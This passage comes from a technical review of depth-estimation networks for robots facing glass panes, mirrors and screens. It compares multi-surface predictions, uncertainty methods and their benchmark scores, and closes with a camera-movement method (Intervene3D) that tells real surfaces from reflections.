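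Bian and colleagues developed their mixture mainly for the edges of objects, where ordinary networks often place points in the gap between foreground and background. They choose the component depth with the highest total density. In the example, the density is 0.4/0.2 = 2 at the pane and 0.6/0.2 = 3 at the wall, so this rule returns the wall. Doubling the wall's spread would halve its density to 1.5, and the rule would return the pane despite its lower weight. On one indoor test set, points near edges were on average 25 mm from the true surfaces with this rule and 114 mm with the mean.

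A pixel at a glass door has two correct depths, that of the glass and that of whatever is behind it, whereas a pixel at an edge usually has only one and the uncertainty is over which one. The team therefore trained a separate version for transparent objects, with two components whose weights no longer have to add up to 1. Training pushes both weights towards 1 on transparent pixels and their sum towards 1 elsewhere. The program returns both depths if the sum exceeds 1.5 and otherwise selects one.

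This cutoff can still leave out a pane. If the pane has a weight of 0.95 and the wall 0.90, the sum is 1.85 and the planner receives both surfaces. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is only 1.4, and with equal spreads the program returns only the wall, even though the pane's weight is above one half.

On LayeredDepth's synthetic images, the two-component network had a relative error of 0.100 on the first layer, compared with 0.158 for Depth Anything 3, the single-depth network it started from, and 0.118 for a two-layer version without the mixture loss. On real photographs, it ordered 80.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 78.9% for Depth Anything 3, but its quadruplet score was lower, at 26.8% compared with 31.4%.

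These scores come from a subset of the photographs and a different procedure, so they can't be compared with the 75.20% above. Bian and colleagues kept only images in which two people agreed that the depth order was visible, because they found many of the original labels too noisy to verify. Wen and colleagues had reported that their labels were 98% accurate, but they checked this on 30 synthetic images.

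### How many surfaces there are

A robot also needs to know how many surfaces lie along each ray. Wen and Deng's network, SeeGroup, predicts up to four depths per pixel in no fixed order. They argue that a fixed order can break up objects. If two glass panels partly overlap, a map of the nearest surfaces contains the whole front panel and only the uncovered part of the rear one, with a sudden jump in depth between them. Without a fixed order, the network can keep each panel in its own map.

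SeeGroup represents each depth as the centre of a curve L_i with the same shape as the mixture components above. The network takes the highest curve at every depth, Λ(x) = max_i L_i(x), and returns the peaks of Λ. At the glass door, ignoring the back of the pane, the main part of the training loss is −log Λ(1.5) − log Λ(4.5). Swapping which curve fits the pane and which fits the wall doesn't change this sum. A second term penalizes curves that are far from every true surface.

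SeeGroup achieved a quadruplet score of 70.09% over all layers of LayeredDepth, compared with 61.34% for a version of Depth Anything V2 that has a separate output for each layer. On layer 1 alone, SeeGroup scored 72.73% and the Depth Anything V2 version scored 65.62%. Wen and Deng acknowledge that the network often predicts too many surfaces, as when it split the back of a glass bottle into two layers.

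*Depth Any Seen* (Xu and Huang, 2026) addresses this problem by giving each of four predicted depths a probability q that its surface is present. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network predicts only two depths, a pane at 1.5 m with q = 0.7 and a wall at 4.5 m with q = 0.95. The probability that both are present is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the probability of the wall alone is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. If the label lists both surfaces, the likelihood contains the first product, multiplied by a measure of how well the depths fit. If it lists only the wall, the likelihood contains the second. The full method adds up the likelihoods of every way to match predictions to labelled surfaces. Training on many images should raise q where a surface is present and lower it where there is none.

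The team compared this with a network that was trained on the same synthetic images and always returns four depths. The first two rows of the table use LayeredDepth's real photographs, and the last two use MD-3k.

| Measure | Always four depths | With presence probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruplets in the right order | 67.4% | 61.7% |
| Absent quadruplets with at least one false surface | 98.4% | 11.6% |
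| Opaque points with a false second surface | 98.5% | 19.2% |
| Glass points with a second surface | 100.0% | 81.5% |

In the same test, the released version of SeeGroup ordered 74.2% of quadruplets correctly but reported false surfaces in all of the absent ones. Presence probabilities therefore remove most of the false surfaces but lower the share of quadruplets ordered correctly.

They also remove some real surfaces. The network returned fewer than two depths at 18.5% of glass points. This figure does not show which surface was missing, but if it was the pane, the robot would again see only the wall. Counting accuracy is not much help either. The network counted surfaces correctly on 88.2% of synthetic pixels, but always answering "one" would have scored 87.49%, because most pixels show a single opaque surface.

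The two studies had different results on whether a free order helps. In Wen and Deng's experiments, a smaller version of SeeGroup scored 69.03% on quadruplets, against 52.68% for a variant with one distribution per layer in a fixed order. Xu and Huang found that a fixed order gave more accurate depths for the second to fourth surfaces and recovered more of them in all four training runs, though it slightly increased false second surfaces on MD-3k. The two teams used different losses, so a fixed order may have been less of a handicap than SeeGroup's comparison suggests.

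### Whether the weights are reliable on glass

None of these results shows that the weights are reliable on glass. Bian and colleagues measure the accuracy of the depths but do not report testing whether a weight of 0.4 corresponds to a 40% chance. Xu and Huang caution that neither the form of their loss nor their test on synthetic images establishes that the presence probabilities are calibrated. Their program keeps any surface with a probability above 0.01. This low cutoff suits a cautious robot, but the error rates in the table apply only to that cutoff.

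Presence probabilities can also give the right expected number of surfaces and still be misleading. In Xu and Huang's example, four predictions each have a presence probability of 0.25. The expected number of surfaces is one, which would be correct for an opaque wall, but the probability of exactly one surface is only 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 42%. A cutoff of 0.01 keeps all four predictions.

Results for sky give some indirect evidence of how reliable the weights are on unfamiliar scenes. Bian and colleagues added a component for sky to their main network and marked a pixel as sky if that component had the largest weight. On one sequence from Sintel, a set of computer-generated videos, the overlap between the marked area and the true sky scored 0.951 out of 1. On another, where sky filled most of the frame, the score was almost zero, which the team attributes to a lack of similar scenes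 in training. The weights for glass could fail in the same way in a building with unusually large panes.

A direct test would group glass pixels by the weight the network gives the nearer surface and count how often a surface is there. Among pixels with a weight near 0.4, about 40% should have one. The test would also need open doorways, because a network that predicted a pane everywhere would look reliable if every test pixel showed glass. LayeredDepth's synthetic images could supply the first results, but a robot designer would also need real photographs with the position of each pane measured.

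## Five uncertainty methods tested on Depth Anything V2

Most depth networks return only one depth per pixel, so a robot using such a network needs an uncertainty estimate to warn it that a glass pane may be there. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, compared five general methods for producing this estimate. They added each method to Depth Anything V2 and fine-tuned the network to predict distances in metres.

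The network has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a smaller depth head, which turns the features into a depth map. The team tested encoders of three sizes. The network with the largest encoder has 335 million parameters.

### How the five methods work

- Learned confidence gives the depth head a second output, C. The loss at each pixel is Cℓ − 0.2 log C, where ℓ measures the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and labelled depths. A low C reduces the cost of an error, but the second term makes low confidence expensive in itself. For a given ℓ, the loss is lowest at C = 0.2/ℓ.
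- The Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or Gaussian loss, also adds a second output, a variance s². If the network predicts a depth μ and the label is y, the loss is ½((y − μ)²/s² + log s²). A large s² reduces the cost of an error, and the logarithm keeps s² from growing everywhere.
- Dropout sampling runs the network ten times on the same image, each time with a random 10% of its units switched off. The mean μ of the ten depths y_t is the estimate, and their variance, Σ(y_t − μ)²/9, is the uncertainty.
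- A sub-ensemble attaches ten depth heads to one shared encoder. The heads start from different random values, and each batch of training images updates only one of them. The mean and variance of the ten outputs again give the depth and the uncertainty.
- Test-time flipping runs the network on the image, a left-right mirrored copy and an upside-down copy. After turning the depth maps back, the program takes their mean and variance.

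Learned confidence has no unit, but the other four methods give a variance. The square root of that variance is in metres, so a robot could compare it with a threshold such as 0.2 m.

The methods also differ in speed. With the largest encoder, the unmodified network, the learned-confidence version and the Gaussian-loss version each take 57 ms per image. The sub-ensemble takes 132 ms, flipping 173 ms and dropout sampling 570 ms. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers about 3 cm in 57 ms and about 28 cm in 570 ms.

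### Results

The team used four datasets: NYU (indoor scenes), Cityscapes (streets), UseGeo (aerial images) and HOPE (household objects). HOPE's training images are computer-generated, but its 457 test images are real photographs.

Landgraf and colleagues count a pixel as accurate if it passes delta-1 and as uncertain if its uncertainty is above the median for that image. Every method therefore flags half of every image, and flagging pixels at random would catch about half of the wrong ones. If a glass door fills 80% of an image and its depth is wrong everywhere, even a perfect method could flag only 50% of the image, so wrong pixels covering at least 30% of the image would be counted as certain.

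These are the results on NYU with the largest encoder:

| Method | Pixels passing delta-1 | Accurate among "certain" pixels | Wrong pixels flagged, as published | Wrong pixels flagged, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 96.4% | – | – | – |
| Learned confidence | 96.3% | 94.6% | 26.8% | 27% |
| Gaussian loss | 95.9% | 98.0% | 91.2% | 76% |
| Dropout sampling | 92.5% | 96.7% | 79.8% | 70% |
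| Sub-ensemble | 96.1% | 96.9% | 73.4% | 60% |
| Test-time flipping | 93.8% | 94.4% | 59.8% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from another published score, the share of all pixels that are either accurate and certain or wrong and uncertain. For the Gaussian loss, this share is 52.1%. Half of all pixels are certain and 98.0% of those are accurate, which accounts for 49.0 percentage points. The other 3.1 points are wrong pixels that the method flagged as uncertain. It missed the wrong pixels in the certain half, which are 2.0% of that half, or 1.0% of all pixels. Wrong pixels therefore make up 4.1% of all pixels, exactly the share that fail delta-1, and the Gaussian loss flagged 3.1/4.1, or about 76%, of them.

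The published 91.2% is probably the average of each image's share, which gives an image with ten wrong pixels the same weight as one with ten thousand. That average favours methods that do well on images with few errors. A glass door produces a large block of wrong pixels in one image, so the recalculated figure is more relevant to a robot. The Gaussian loss ranks first on both measures. The pixels it missed would fill a square of about 55 by 55 pixels in an average NYU image.

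The same arithmetic suggests a misprint in the depth scores for dropout sampling, which are identical for the middle and largest encoders. The listed share of pixels passing delta-1 with the largest encoder is 92.5%, but the uncertainty scores imply 94.5%.

Learned confidence did much worse than random flags, and its "certain" pixels were less accurate than the image as a whole. A reversed sign could explain this. Training makes the confidence C high where the error is low, but the team writes that it interprets the confidences as uncertainties. If its program flagged the pixels with the highest C, it flagged those predicted to be most reliable, and reversing the order would raise the share of wrong pixels flagged to about 73%. Results on the other datasets are inconclusive, because the method flagged 61.9% of wrong pixels on Cityscapes with the smallest encoder.

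The published shares for the largest encoder vary considerably between datasets:

| Method | NYU | Cityscapes | UseGeo | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned confidence | 26.8% | 48.8% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Gaussian loss | 91.2% | 62.0% | 29.4% | 60.8% |
| Dropout sampling | 79.8% | 58.4% | 66.9% | 58.0% |
| Sub-ensemble | 73.4% | 56.8% | 57.7% | 57.4% |
| Test-time flipping | 59.8% | 43.1% | 59.6% | 57.6% |

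The Gaussian loss came first on three datasets but did worse than chance on the aerial images. The team thinks this probably happened because the large distances in those images produce very large loss values, and the team had not adjusted the training settings to compensate. A designer who changes the range of distances would have to test the uncertainty estimates again.

### What missing reference depth hides

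None of the four datasets has separate scores for glass or mirrors, and the NYU scores may be a poor guide to performance on them. Depth sensors are unreliable on mirrors, so Karim and colleagues use mirror planes that people placed by hand in NYU images.

Where the sensor returned no depth, there is no measurement to train on or score against. The loss for learned confidence, for example, counts only pixels with a valid reference depth. NYU also includes depth maps in which software has filled in missing values from the surroundings, but scoring against those values would compare the network's predictions with guesses.

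Where the sensor recorded the background, a network that makes the same mistake counts as correct, as on KITTI. The uncertainty score also penalizes useful warnings there. At the glass door, a depth of 4.5 m with an uncertainty of 2 m would count as a false alarm. Such errors in the reference depth can change which method looks best. *Mirror3D* (2021) evaluated depth methods on images with mirrors from Matterport3D, another indoor dataset, and found that scoring them against the original, imperfect reference depth gave the wrong ranking.

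Missing depth may also have distorted the results on Cityscapes and HOPE. On HOPE with the middle encoder, the Gaussian loss flagged 62.2% of wrong pixels as uncertain. The half of the pixels rated more certain should then be more accurate than the image as a whole, but the published accuracy is 49.7% for that half and 61.9% for all pixels. The calculation that worked for NYU implies that 59.9% of pixels counted as wrong in the uncertainty scores, compared with 38.1% in the depth scores.

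Cityscapes has a similar gap of nearly the same size for every method, as if about a quarter of all pixels had been added to the wrong ones. The uncertainty scores may have counted pixels without a reference depth as wrong, which would explain the gap. In that case, the Cityscapes and HOPE columns partly measure whether uncertainty is high where the reference is missing. Some of those pixels may show glass, but the scores cannot separate them from sky or anything else without a reference depth.

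None of the team's hand-picked examples shows an error on glass or a mirror. In one NYU image, the Gaussian loss gave high uncertainty around object edges and at two open doors. The team thinks the rooms behind the doors were deeper than most of the training data, in which depth was capped at 5 m. In another, flipping missed a large error on the back of a chair.

### What the Gaussian loss learns on glass

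The formula for the Gaussian loss shows what a network trained with it would learn from glass with inconsistent labels. Suppose its training images show many panes like the one in the running example. A share p of the labels give the pane's depth, 1.5 m, and the rest give the wall's, 4.5 m. Assume nothing in the images reveals which depth a pane's label gives.

Setting the derivatives of the average loss with respect to μ and s² to zero gives the mean and variance of the labels, so μ = 4.5 − 3p and s = 3√(p(1 − p)). The pane is 3(1 − p) in front of the predicted depth, or √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations.

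| Labels that give the pane | Predicted depth | Standard deviation | Distance from prediction to pane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 m | 1.50 m | 1.0 deviations |
| 20% | 3.90 m | 1.20 m | 2.0 deviations |
| 5% | 4.35 m | 0.65 m | 4.4 deviations |
| 1% | 4.47 m | 0.30 m | 9.9 deviations |
| 0% | 4.50 m | 0 m | no limit |

When the labels are evenly split, the predicted depth is useless because nothing is 3 m away, but the deviation of 1.5 m is a good warning. The mixture outputs described earlier would keep the two depths separate. As fewer labels give the pane, the prediction moves towards the wall and the deviation shrinks. When every label gives the wall, the warning disappears, and in practice s would fall to the level of ordinary measurement noise, perhaps a few centimetres.

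The danger in the middle rows depends on how the robot uses s. A robot that rejects any depth with a deviation s above 0.2 m would still stop at 5% and at 1%, because s falls below 0.2 m only when fewer than about 1 in 220 labels give the pane's depth. But at 5%, a planner that assumes the space is clear up to two deviations short of the predicted depth would treat the first 3.04 m as free and drive into the glass. A Gaussian with the mean and deviation from the 5% row gives a chance below 1 in 100,000 of a surface at 1.5 m or nearer, although one label in twenty puts a surface there.

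Holes in the sensor data can lower p. Suppose the sensor gives no reading at 60 of 100 glass pixels, the wall's depth at 38 and the pane's at 2. The loss ignores the 60 holes, though that many failed readings could have been a useful sign of glass. The network therefore learns from the other 40 labels, of which 5% give the pane's depth.

If the network can tell the images apart, it could learn which labelling convention goes with which kind of image and predict 4.5 m for some panes and 1.5 m for others, both with low uncertainty. Fine-tuning on a single dataset, as Landgraf and colleagues did, also makes it more likely that the labels follow a single convention. The predicted variance therefore measures how much the labels disagree for images that the network cannot tell apart, and it can be low when those labels agree on the wrong surface.

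### Why ensemble members can share an error

An ensemble measures something different, namely how far its members are from one another. Suppose five depth heads return 4.45 m at the glass door and five return 4.55 m. Their average is 4.5 m and their standard deviation is about 5 cm. For any ensemble,

average squared error = (error of the mean)² + variance of the members.

The mean squared error of the ten heads is 3² + 0.05² = 9.0025 m². The ensemble's variance is only 0.0025 m², because the other 9 m² comes from a 3 m error that all ten heads share.

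Heads trained on the same labels can make the same error on glass. If the labels always give the distance to the wall behind the pane, a head that returns 4.5 m for a wall at that distance is correct by its training. Different random starting values can lead the heads to fit the labels differently, but they don't provide any evidence of the pane. In a sub-ensemble, the heads also receive the same features, so none can use a reflection or smudge that the encoder has discarded.

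Ensembles can fail to flag glass even when its labels are evenly split, a case that the Gaussian loss flags clearly. Suppose each head trains on a different set of 100 panes and minimizes squared error, so that it predicts the average label. The share of labels that give the pane varies between heads by about 5 percentage points. Since the two surfaces are 3 m apart, the predictions vary by about 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 m around 3 m. A disagreement threshold of 0.2 m would accept that depth, although it is 1.5 m from both surfaces. With more panes per head, the disagreement would shrink further, because more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, as it should, but does not make the glass less ambiguous.

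Ensembles are more useful where the scene itself is unfamiliar. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) shows that epistemic uncertainty rises on things absent from training, such as a dog and a Van Gogh painting. A room behind glass or reflected in a mirror looks like an ordinary room, so epistemic uncertainty may not rise there. All the study's models were also overconfident in a test on computer-generated indoor scenes.

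Predictions can differ more between networks with different designs and training data. *Reflection-aware Generative Novel View Synthesis* (Kim et al., 2026) compared three general-purpose 3D networks on mirrors. DUSt3R tended to reconstruct the mirror as a hole in the wall, while Pi3 and Depth Anything 3 reconstructed it as either a flat surface or a hole, depending on the scene. If half the networks in a set predicted 1.5 m and the other half 4.5 m, the standard deviation would be at least 1.5 m.

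A robot that runs only one network could also use such instability to estimate uncertainty. *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) keeps a compact 3D record of a network's earlier predictions and compares each new depth map with it. When the predicted depth of a chair is inconsistent between video frames, the uncertainty there rises. Combined with a learned variance, the method improved calibration by 24–28% over an ensemble on 100 indoor video sequences, using 3% of the energy. It requires the camera's position and assumes that nothing in the scene moves.

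This method should detect the conflict if the network alternates between 1.5 m and 4.5 m as the robot approaches the mirror, but it can't detect the error if the network returns the virtual image's depth in every frame, because those predictions agree. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that consistently biased predictions can lead to overconfidence. They compare whole regions as well as single points, which catches some of these failures, but a virtual image is also consistent across its whole region.

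### A mirror with raised uncertainty

There is some evidence that an uncertainty estimate can work on a mirror. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Xiang, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) shows an NYU image in which the network's depth estimates inside a mirror had high uncertainty and were wrong according to the reference.

Their network divides the range of depths into intervals and gives each interval m a probability p_m. The estimated depth is the probability-weighted average, and the uncertainty is proportional to the entropy, −Σ p_m log p_m. If the network puts all the probability in one interval, the entropy is 0. If it splits the probability evenly between the intervals at 1.5 m and 4.5 m, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. A 5% to 95% split gives about 0.20. Entropy alone does not depend on how far apart the intervals are, so an even split between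 4.4 m and 4.5 m would also give 0.69.

Training includes a term that links the uncertainty to the error. For two random pixels with errors r and r′ and uncertainties u and u′, the penalty is

max(0, (r − r′) − (u − u′)).

In the running example, suppose the network returns 4.5 m at the mirror with an uncertainty of 0.10, and the floor has an error of 0.02 m and an uncertainty of 0.05. If the label gives the mirror's surface, r is 3 m and the penalty is 2.98 − 0.05 = 2.93, so training raises the uncertainty at the mirror. If the label gives the virtual image, r is zero and there is no penalty in this order, but with the two pixels swapped the penalty is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, so training lowers the mirror's uncertainty relative to the floor's.

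The warning in the picture is therefore compatible with the problem of shared labels. The reference depth in that mirror differed from the network's estimate, so NYU evidently contains some mirrors with labels like this. Training on such inconsistent labels would lead the network to predict high uncertainty in mirrors. But the study shows only one mirror and gives no overall figures for mirrors, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

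Uncertainty was fairly weakly correlated with error over whole NYU images. Xiang and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the pixels by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With the same type of encoder, the correlation was 0.25 for their method, 0.20 for dropout and 0.19 for an ensemble. Their best encoder raised it to 0.33. They prefer this measure to AUSE because AUSE also falls when the depth becomes more accurate, even if the uncertainty is no better.

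### Evidential methods

The Gaussian loss gives one variance and does not say how much training data supports it. Evidential regression, which Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Deep Evidential Regression*, adds that information without running several networks. The network returns four numbers for each pixel: a depth γ, two measures of evidence υ and α, and a measure of spread β. Then

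aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1) and epistemic variance = β/(υ(α − 1)).

One can read υ as the number of imaginary observations behind the estimated depth. With υ = 10, α = 6 and β = 0.05 m², the aleatoric standard deviation is 0.1 m and the epistemic standard deviation is about 0.03 m.

The training loss fits these values to the labels and adds a penalty proportional to |y − γ|(2υ + α), which grows with the evidence when the prediction γ misses the label y. At the glass door, a prediction of 4.5 m with the values above gets a penalty of 3 × 26 = 78 units if the label is 1.5 m. If the label is 4.5 m, the penalty is zero however strong the evidence is. Training on many windows labelled with their backgrounds would therefore lead the network to output strong evidence for the wrong surface.

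Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trust It or Not*, extended the method to networks that predict a 3D point for each pixel from a pair of images. They attached it to one such network, MASt3R, and compared it with other methods on ScanNet++, a set of indoor scenes:

| Method | AUSE | Rank correlation | Time per image pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASt3R's own confidence | 0.075 | 0.28 | 49 ms |
| Gaussian variance | 0.072 | 0.35 | 70 ms |
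| Evidential (Trust3R) | 0.044 | 0.49 | 81 ms |
| Dropout, 16 runs | 0.099 | 0.19 | 1,226 ms |
| Ensemble of five | 0.038 | 0.39 | 317 ms |

Here the ensemble has a much lower AUSE than the Gaussian variance, whereas Landgraf and colleagues found that the Gaussian loss beat their sub-ensemble. Zhu and colleagues used five separately trained models, which can differ from each other more than ten heads sharing one encoder can. Their ensemble also had little more than half the mean error of the evidential version, which lowers AUSE for the reason Xiang and colleagues give. By rank correlation, the ensemble is only slightly ahead of the Gaussian variance. How the methods rank evidently depends on the network and the score, so the NYU results for Depth Anything V2 may not hold elsewhere.

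### Gradient-based estimates

Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, name reflecting materials as one cause of wrong depths and propose an uncertainty estimate for networks that are already trained. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* extends the method, which works in four steps:

1. The network estimates a depth d for the image, and a left-right flipped copy supplies a reference depth d_ref, as in test-time flipping.
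2. The program computes the loss (d − d_ref)².
3. It calculates how strongly this loss depends on the features a inside the depth head. This gradient is 2(d − d_ref) × ∂d/∂a.
4. At each location it takes the largest gradient over all the features, enlarges the result to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

The gradient adds information about how sensitive the depth is to the features. On KITTI, with a network trained on video, the plain difference between the two maps had an AUSE of 0.044, and using the gradient lowered it to 0.029. On NYU, with a network trained on measured depth, the gradient lowered AUSE only from 0.067 to 0.062, and an ensemble scored 0.057.

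At the glass door, the first factor determines the result. If the network returns 4.5 m for both the image and its flipped copy, d − d_ref is zero and the pixel contributes nothing to the gradient, however sensitive its depth is. A difference of 10 cm gives a factor of 0.2, and a switch from 4.5 m to 1.5 m gives a factor of 6. Rescaling each image to run from 0 to 1 also removes the unit, so the robot cannot apply its 0.2 m threshold.

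The reference depth appears to limit the method. When the team replaced the flipped estimate with NYU's measured depth, AUSE fell from 0.062 to 0.020. A robot has no such measurement, but a reference whose errors differ from the network's own could make the gradient much more informative. For glass, that reference would have to come from something other than another prediction by the same network.

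### A test on transparent objects

None of these studies reports how a network's uncertainty inside panes or mirrors compares with its errors there. The closest is a test by Zhu and colleagues on 32 scenes with transparent and reflective objects from the TRICKY contest. The evidential uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.479 and MASt3R's own confidence had 0.452, both slightly worse than the 0.5 expected by chance.

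The test measures whether high uncertainty falls along object edges, so these figures are not evidence that the uncertainty fails inside glass. It counts as positive only a ring a few pixels wide along the edge of each object, where the team expects severe errors. Every other pixel counts as negative, including the object's interior. The test does not check whether the depth in either area is wrong. If a network correctly gave high uncertainty to an entire glass door, this test would count most of the door as false alarms.

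A related problem appears in robot grasping. *UA-Depth* (2026) reports that uncertainty is less effective at correcting depth where the sensor's own readings are biased.

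## Twelve networks facing mirrors and screens

Most of the uncertainty methods described so far use the same image as the depth estimate. Karim and colleagues argue that in some scenes no network, however good, can locate the first physical surface from this image. They tested twelve released monocular networks on mirrors and on pictures of scenes, and they propose moving the camera to find out which surface is real.

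### One image, four explanations

A camera records only the light that reaches it from each direction. In the running example, the robot could see the same patterned wall at an apparent depth of 4.5 m in four situations. The light could come through an open doorway or through a closed glass door 1.5 m away. It could come from a wall behind the robot, reflected by a mirror 1.5 m away. Or a screen 1.5 m away could emit light of the same colour in the same direction. If the light matches at every pixel, the four images are identical.

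A network that computes its output from the image alone must then return the same depth and uncertainty in all four cases. A depth of 4.5 m is correct only for the doorway, and 1.5 m is correct for the other three. More training can change which cases the network gets wrong, but it cannot make the network right in all four.

The network could still give a warning by reporting its uncertainty, which it could learn to do from correctly labelled examples of all four cases. If the four cases were equally common, the surface would be at 1.5 m with 75% probability and at 4.5 m with 25% probability. That distribution has a standard deviation of 1.3 m, far above the robot's threshold of 0.2 m.

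The argument also applies only when the images are identical. Real mirrors and panes usually have frames, smudges or other clues. The team's simulated scenes have none of these. Each consists of 40 points inside a rectangular opening, and the versions with different explanations match to within a trillionth of a pixel. A classifier choosing among three explanations for one such image was right exactly a third of the time, as expected.

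HetNet, a network trained to find mirrors, marked 96.7% of the mirrors in one of the team's test sets of real photographs. Those photographs evidently contain clues a network can use to detect mirrors. But the test scored only mirrors, so it doesn't show how often HetNet would mistake an open doorway for one.

### Results for each network

Karim and colleagues used three sets of images. The first has 123 frames from Mirror3D, in which people marked the plane of each mirror by hand. The second has 1,433 views of mirrors from ScanNet++, where a laser-scanned model of the room gives the position of the glass. The third has 404 of the photographs that Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) took for *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*. These show printed sheets, posters and monitors that depict scenes with depth, but the true surface is flat.

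On Mirror3D and the photographs of pictures, the team fitted the scale and shift of each depth map outside the mirror or picture and then measured the error inside it. The table gives four failure rates:

| Network | Mirror3D: surface behind the glass | Mirror3D: error larger inside mirror than outside | ScanNet++: surface more than 10% off | Pictures: error larger inside than outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
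| Depth Anything V2 Small | 32.5% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 28.2% |
| Depth Anything V2 Base | 30.1% | 71.5% | 24.9% | 32.7% |
| Depth Anything V2 Large | 27.6% | 65.0% | 23.6% | 35.9% |
| Depth Anything 3 Small | 59.3% | 79.7% | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Depth Anything 3 Base | 56.9% | 76.4% | 40.0% | 37.1% |
| Depth Anything 3 Large | 42.3% | 75.6% | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Depth Pro | 28.5% | 65.0% | 31.3% | 27.5% |
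| MoGe-2 | 22.8% | 74.8% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| MoGe-3 | 23.6% | 73.2% | 19.4% | 21.8% |
| Metric3D Small | 66.7% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 32.9% |
| Metric3D Large | 32.5% | 41.5% | 74.8% | 29.5% |
| UniDepth V2 | 19.5% | 62.6% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| Average | 36.9% | 69.1% | 35.3% | 33.4% |

The networks differ widely on the same mirrors. Karim and colleagues found no overall relation between a network's size and its failures, but in each of the three families with several sizes, larger versions placed the surface behind the glass less often. This pattern did not hold for pictures, where the largest Depth Anything V2 did worse than the smallest.

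The 36.9% figure is hard to interpret alone because it counts a depth estimate 1 cm behind the glass the same as one 3 m behind it. Even an accurate network with small random errors would estimate a depth behind the glass about half the time. The ScanNet++ column measures serious errors more clearly. For a mirror 1.5 m away, it counts only depths wrong by more than 15 cm, and on average the networks made such errors in 35.3% of views.

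Comparing the error inside a mirror with the error outside can also mislead. Metric3D Large has the best score on that measure and by far the worst on ScanNet++. It may be inaccurate across the whole image, which would make its mirror depths look good by comparison.

The team calls the ScanNet++ errors "confidently wrong" because the networks always output a depth estimate. It did not check whether the networks' uncertainty was low where the errors occurred, so the share of confident errors this large could be anywhere from zero to the figures in the table.

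### Pictures compared with mirrors

The depth error was larger inside the picture than outside it for 59.1% of posters and 47.2% of printed sheets, but for only about 12% of monitors. Many of these errors were small. In a subset of sheets and posters, the median depth error was 4.35%, or about 6.5 cm for a poster 1.5 m away.

The reference depth supplied with one group of photographs placed the monitor screen about 2.9 px of disparity too near. A network that measured the screen correctly would usually have counted as a failure against that reference, so Karim and colleagues recalculated it from the original stereo images.

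Stereo networks handle pictures much better than monocular networks do, because the ink or the lit pixels are on the physical surface. When a stereo network matches a printed tree in two images, it gets the distance to the paper, whereas at a mirror or pane it usually misses the surface. Yao and colleagues measured the share of pixels with a disparity error above 2 px:

| Network | Pictures | Booster, transparent regions | Booster, other regions |
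|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (monocular) | 61.45% | 77.98% | 47.25% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 24.32% | 67.84% | 13.10% |
| Yao and colleagues' combination | 26.72% | 56.77% | 10.06% |

The combined method uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to estimate where the stereo depth is reliable. It improved results on Booster's transparent regions but still got more than half of those pixels wrong.

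### How a camera movement helps

A second view can reveal differences that the first image hides. Suppose the robot sees two objects inside the door frame, at apparent depths of 3 m and 4.5 m, and moves 12 cm to the right. With its focal length of 700 px, an object at depth Z shifts by 84/Z px in the image:

| Explanation | Shift of nearer object | Shift of farther object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
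| Open doorway | 28 px | 18.7 px | 9.3 px |
| Glass pane | 28 px | 18.7 px | 9.3 px |
| Mirror | 28 px | 18.7 px | 9.3 px |
| Screen at 1.5 m | 56 px | 56 px | 0 px |

The screen is easy to rule out because everything on it moves together. Even if the robot doesn't know how far away the screen is, it can use the difference between the two shifts. For objects at depths Z₁ and Z₂, a difference of δ pixels requires a sideways movement of at least

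B = δ / (f × |1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂|).

Detecting a 1 px difference between objects at 3 m and 4.5 m takes only 1.3 cm of camera movement, but it takes 28 cm if the objects are at 4.4 m and 4.5 m. No movement would reveal a screen that tracks the viewer and adjusts its picture to match.

Telling a mirror from an opening requires another cue, such as the robot's own reflection. The simulated camera carries markers that are out of view at first. If a movement brings a marker's reflection into view, the apparent opening cannot be a doorway.

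Karim and colleagues' method, Intervene3D, chooses the movement in advance:

1. A monocular network estimates depth from the first image.
2. The program builds a model of the scene for each explanation. All the models reproduce the first image.
3. It predicts the new view under each explanation for 33 options: shifts of 5 to 30 cm, turns of 5° or 10°, and staying still.
4. For each option, it measures how far apart the predictions of every two explanations are. It takes the root-mean-square distance in pixels between the predicted positions of the points and adds 4 px for each point that only one explanation makes visible.
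5. It picks the movement for which the smallest of these separations is largest, ignoring pairs that no movement can separate.
6. After the movement, it compares the new view with the predictions and updates the probability of each explanation. It gives the most probable explanation and its first physical surface, or abstains if it still cannot separate the remaining explanations.

Step 5 is called maximin selection. The obvious alternative is to choose the movement with the largest total separation, which can leave one pair unresolved:

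| Movement | Opening and screen | Mirror and screen | Opening and mirror | Total | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 px | 12 px | 0 px | 24 px | 0 px |
| B | 5 px | 9 px | 4 px | 18 px | 4 px |

Movement A has the larger total but leaves the robot unable to distinguish an opening from a mirror. The program uses maximin selection and so chooses B, which brings one reflected marker into view. If the object is a mirror, the new view differs from the mirror prediction by 0 px, the opening prediction by 4 px and the screen prediction by 9 px. The program multiplies each prior probability by e⁻ᵈ, where d is the difference in pixels. If the three priors are equal, the probability of a mirror becomes 1/(1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁹), or about 98%.

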